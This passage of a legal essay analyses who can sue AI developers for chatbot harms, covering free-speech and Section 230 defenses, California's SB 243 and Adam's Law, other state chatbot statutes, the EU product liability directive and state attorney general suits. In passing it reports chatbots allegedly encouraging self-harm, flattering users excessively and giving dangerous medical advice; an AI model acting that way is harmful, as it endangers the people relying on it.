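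Judges therefore have precedents on both sides, and much will depend on which kind of speech they think a chatbot's output resembles. A long conversation about philosophy looks like a book, but when a man describes his symptoms and the chatbot tells him to stay in a recliner, the exchange looks more like a medical consultation.

Plaintiffs would prefer to avoid the comparison by suing over conduct. Joshi has told the Florida court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. This argument works best for what a company does apart from the words its model writes. Failing to test the model, act on a safety alert or suspend a dangerous account isn't speech in any ordinary sense. Neither is failing to call the police, which is what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, so the First Amendment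 is probably a smaller obstacle for them than the rule against liability for nonfeasance.

It works less well for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. A developer can say that a model's tone is as expressive as a novelist's, and Goldman argues that designing an app is itself expression. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. He made that argument in May 2025, and it is weaker now because the next month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

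Some companies may lose both the Section 230 and First Amendment defenses. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. He reasoned that the First Amendment did not protect a feed driven by users' own interests, because it reflects the users rather than the platform. The ruling is on appeal. In a second alert, Crowell & Moring infers that Section 230 should still protect such a feed, but that a feature that adds new material to users' posts could lose both defenses. A chatbot that adapts to each user's tastes could lose both too. Its developer counts as the author of its answers under Section 230, but might still fail to persuade a judge that they express the developer's own message.

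### What repealing the shield would change

Congress can't remove the First Amendment defense, but it can amend Section 230. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude claims based on generative AI from its protection. Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a broader bill that would repeal all of Section 230 after two years. As of June 2026, Marcus knew of no vote on it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

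Courts seem likely to conclude that, under existing law, developers themselves provide their models' answers, in which case the 2023 bill would have changed less than its supporters hoped. It would mainly have affected doubtful cases, such as quoted search results and answers that users manipulated a model into giving. Its main benefit would have been to settle the question without years of litigation. Fully repealing Section 230 would affect social media companies much more than AI developers, because users write most of what those companies display.

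Neither bill would have created a duty of care. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so repealing it would only restore whatever duties state law already imposes. Repeal would probably not help the tenant who wasted $900 on a plumber. Section 230 is probably no obstacle to him now, because the model wrote the advice about his landlord, but he still has no negligence claim against the developer unless he can show a relationship with it.

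## Can legislatures create the duty directly?

Courts develop duties one case at a time, and in the chatbot suits they have barely begun. A legislature can create a duty directly by statute, but it must decide who has to act, whom the rule protects and who may sue when a company breaks it. Most American AI statutes define the first two groups broadly but are more restrictive about who may sue.

### California's companion-chatbot laws

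The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to reach some general-purpose chatbots.

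The duties fall on the "operator", the person who makes the chatbot platform available in California. An operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users in crisis to a hotline. It must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT. But if another firm builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, that firm is the operator and OpenAI probably isn't.

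Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute does not limit this right to users. Suppose an operator has no protocol, and its chatbot encourages a user to kill himself. The user then drives into oncoming traffic and injures another driver. The injured driver could argue that the statute gives him a claim without any special relationship. He would still have to prove that a protocol would have prevented the crash, and a court might decide that the legislature meant to protect only users.

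In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it. The law requires chatbot operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot. By default, they must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, simulating romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult.

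These rules cover many of the design complaints in *Garcia* and the ChatGPT suits. A plaintiff who can show that an operator ignored one of them has a much easier argument than one who must persuade a jury that a careful company would have thought of it. The law also requires operators to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it. These records should help families prove what happened.

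But the right to sue is narrower than under SB 243. Only a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, can sue, and only over some of the law's requirements. There is no $1,000 minimum award. A claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The text does not mention wrongful death, so parents in the Raines' position would probably still need an ordinary tort claim. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

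Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. The suicide protocol for all users continues throughout.

### The other states, and people who aren't users

By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Chatbot laws*), but the laws differ on who can enforce them. Oregon's law closely follows SB 243, with the same choice between actual damages and $1,000 per violation (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington instead treats a violation as an unfair practice under its Consumer Protection Act. A court can award up to triple damages, with the increase capped at $25,000 (Mondaq, *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*). But that Act compensates people for injury to their "business or property", so a family whose child is hurt may recover little.

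Oregon and Washington also define an operator more broadly than California does, to include a company that controls the chatbot or access to it. A plaintiff could argue that this definition covers a developer that can cut off a customer's use of its model. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Idaho's and Nebraska's follow in July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

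Connecticut and Rhode Island have come closest to addressing the problem in the Tumbler Ridge cases. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that the two states' crisis protocols cover threats to other people as well as to the user. But these protocols direct the user to help, and giving the user a hotline number would not have warned anyone at the school.

Adam's Law may give some victims a claim of their own. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. The law defines a child as a person under 18, not a user under 18, so a classmate whom the user hurts could argue that he can sue too. The operator would reply that the legislature meant to protect only the children who use its chatbot. An adult victim, such as a teacher, has no claim under the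 statute. She could plead negligence per se, as Winters does, but that would help her prove only that the operator was careless. To establish a duty, she would do better to rely on *Weirum* and argue that the chatbot's encouragement made the danger worse.

### Duties that only the state can enforce

Other statutes address much larger disasters but give victims no claim. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

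New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and the state attorney general enforces it. Someone injured because a developer ignored its own safety framework can't sue under either law.

California had earlier considered writing the duty of care into a statute. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to keep them from causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill listed factors for judges to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how it compared with other developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost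 regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

SB 1047 would have helped victims less than its wording suggests, because the attorney general would have enforced it and California's Civil Code already requires everyone to use ordinary care. The bill would have helped an injured person mainly by making it hard for a developer to deny that it owed strangers a duty over a disaster that the legislature had specifically told it to take care to prevent.

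SB 53 could still help victims indirectly. If a developer publishes a framework and then departs from it, a future plaintiff can use the framework as evidence that the developer considered a precaution worthwhile. This may tempt developers to promise less. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society largely depends on them to discover those risks. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check what developers are doing before anyone is hurt. A mandatory reporting rule addresses part of that problem by prohibiting developers from withholding the dangers they know about, but they can still avoid looking for dangers.

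### Taking away a defense

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it creates no duty of care. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) linked the law to cases in which AI had allegedly coaxed children into self-harm. The law applies whoever the plaintiff is, so it would help the neighbor with the scarred lungs as much as a paying user.

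The law stops a developer from arguing that its model made its own decision and nobody is responsible, but it leaves most other defenses alone. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's answer. Lawyers will probably present the autonomy argument as a foreseeability argument, and the dispute will be over what testing would have revealed.

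### Product claims open to anyone injured

A statute can avoid the need for a relationship more directly by classifying AI systems as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do this across the United States. Injured people could sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and a deployer that substantially changed a system could be treated as a developer. Courts would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, a question that has occupied much of the American litigation. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

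The European Union has already done something similar. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive on product liability and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states implement a directive through their own legislation, so claimants will sue under national law.

Any natural person who suffers covered damage can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. The directive expressly defines software as a product, including software accessed over the internet. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

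The directive lets individuals, but not businesses, claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property or data used only for professional purposes. It also excludes pure economic loss, so the tenant who wasted $900 on a plumber could not claim under it.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model's weights without charge would ordinarily be exempt, but a firm that put the model into a commercial app could be liable for a defect that came from the model. If the house-cleaning app were sold in Europe, the neighbor could therefore sue the app's maker even if the model's developer was exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company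 that gives a model away to attract customers to its other services. A free release can still be commercial, and a license that restricts use may not count as open source.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal from 2022, covered fault-based claims but would not have created a general duty of care. If a defendant had breached an existing duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

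National law therefore still governs losses outside the product directive, and it differs between countries. In France, people are generally liable for damage caused by their fault, with no separate duty requirement, so the tenant has a plausible claim there. Germany's main negligence provision protects interests such as life, health and property but does not cover purely financial loss, so he faces much the same difficulty there as in the United States.

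### The wrong dose in Europe and in California

Suppose the clinic whose app recommended too much painkiller is in France, and both the app and the model came onto the market in 2027. The patient can claim against the clinic as the maker of the app, and against the developer as the maker of a defective component. She doesn't need a contract with either, or evidence that the developer skipped medical testing. The developer can avoid liability if the defect came from the clinic's design or its instructions to the model.

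The developer's best defense may be that the patient was harmed by information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. This is close to the American mushroom case. The patient would answer that the directive names software as a product, and that this software's function is to recommend doses. I think she has the better argument, because if every harmful output were excluded as information, the software provision would cover little in a chatbot case. But no court has had the chance to decide the question under the new directive.

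The driver she hit can claim on the same terms, although he must prove that the defective app caused the crash. The patient's brother has a better chance than in America if doctors recognize his anxiety as a psychological injury, but a national court may still consider his harm too indirect. The clinic can't use the directive to recover its lost business.

In California, the patient would start from section 1714 of the Civil Code, which sets out a general duty of ordinary care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited another provision, which binds every person "without contract" to avoid injuring others. The patient would have to show that the developer was careless, and its failure to test the model on medical questions would help her do so. AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the model's autonomy,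 but the developer could still blame the clinic for not checking the app. Strict liability would be available only if the court treated the app or the model as a product.

The other claimants would fare much as they do under American law generally. The injured driver can rely on the same duty, while the brother would almost certainly lose and the clinic would have to rely on its contract.

The chatbot statutes probably add nothing, because an app for medication questions is unlikely to count as a companion. If it did, and the patient were 15, Adam's Law would require the clinic, as the operator, to take reasonable measures to stop the app from treating her, unless the app was a regulated medical device.

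### When a state sues

State attorneys general can avoid the question of duty by suing under consumer-protection statutes, which forbid certain business practices. The state has to prove the practice, but not that the company owed a duty to a particular victim.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task while knowing otherwise. Under Florida's statute, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Even without a false statement, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the balancing in an ordinary negligence case, but the state does not have to establish a duty of care.

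The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, though OpenAI would surely dispute that way of counting.

Besides suing under its consumer statute, Florida sued for negligence and gross negligence, alleging that the defendants owed a duty to the state itself and had assumed it voluntarily as a condition of selling ChatGPT there. These counts look much weaker than the statutory claims, because selling a product does not ordinarily amount to a promise to protect the state government, and much of the state's loss is the cost of other people's injuries. British Columbia faces the same difficulty in its Tumbler Ridge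 suit. Florida's public nuisance claim, over harm to the community's health and safety, does not require a duty to any one person, but the state still alleges that OpenAI behaved unreasonably.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, sharing lawyers and large parts of their complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and they also object to its collection of children's data. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face. California sued in November. Its Unfair Competition Law, like Florida's statute, allows public prosecutors to act against unlawful or unfair business practices without identifying a person to whom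 the company owed a duty.

A statutory duty would make a large difference in Arizona. Under *Quiroz*, foreseeable danger alone does not create a duty there, so a stranger hurt by a chatbot would have a difficult negligence case. MultiState reports that the governor vetoed a companion-chatbot bill in June. The attorney general can still take OpenAI to court over the same product.

These suits are an imperfect substitute for private claims. A judge can order a company to change its product, which a single injured plaintiff rarely achieves, and the litigation may uncover documents that help victims. But civil penalties usually go to the government, and a ruling that OpenAI misled consumers would not establish that it owed a duty to people those consumers hurt.

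### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override many of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a national framework, with an exception for child-safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. According to MultiState, comprehensive federal AI legislation was still stalled in June 2026.

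If Congress acts, the wording of the statute may determine whether the duty of care survives. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" about cigarette advertising blocked some ordinary tort claims as well as statutes. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that a federal boating law did not block a tort claim over an unguarded propeller. That law displaced any state "law or regulation" but expressly preserved common-law liability. A bill meant to stop states from passing AI statutes could therefore leave the judge-made duty intact or unintentionally abolish it.

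### Unofficial standards

The American Law Institute, whose Restatements underlie much of this law, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 under Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The project is drafting "principles", a format the institute uses partly for areas with little settled law and often addresses to legislatures as well as judges. Principles aren't binding, but neither was section 7 until courts such as Iowa's adopted it. A clear statement that developers owe a duty to strangers could influence states with no precedent.

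The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, is more likely to matter after a court has found a duty. Jurors can consider industry practice, but it does not settle what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though most tugs didn't carry them. A developer that kept its commitments could cite that as evidence of care, and a plaintiff could reply that the commitments were too weak.

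Suppose a signatory promised to let outside experts audit its safety work, skipped the audit and released a model that injured someone. The promise would be good evidence that an audit was practical, but it would probably not create a duty to the injured person. She would ordinarily have to show that she relied on the promise or that making it increased her danger. An attorney general could have an easier case, because a company that advertises a commitment it isn't keeping may be deceiving its customers.
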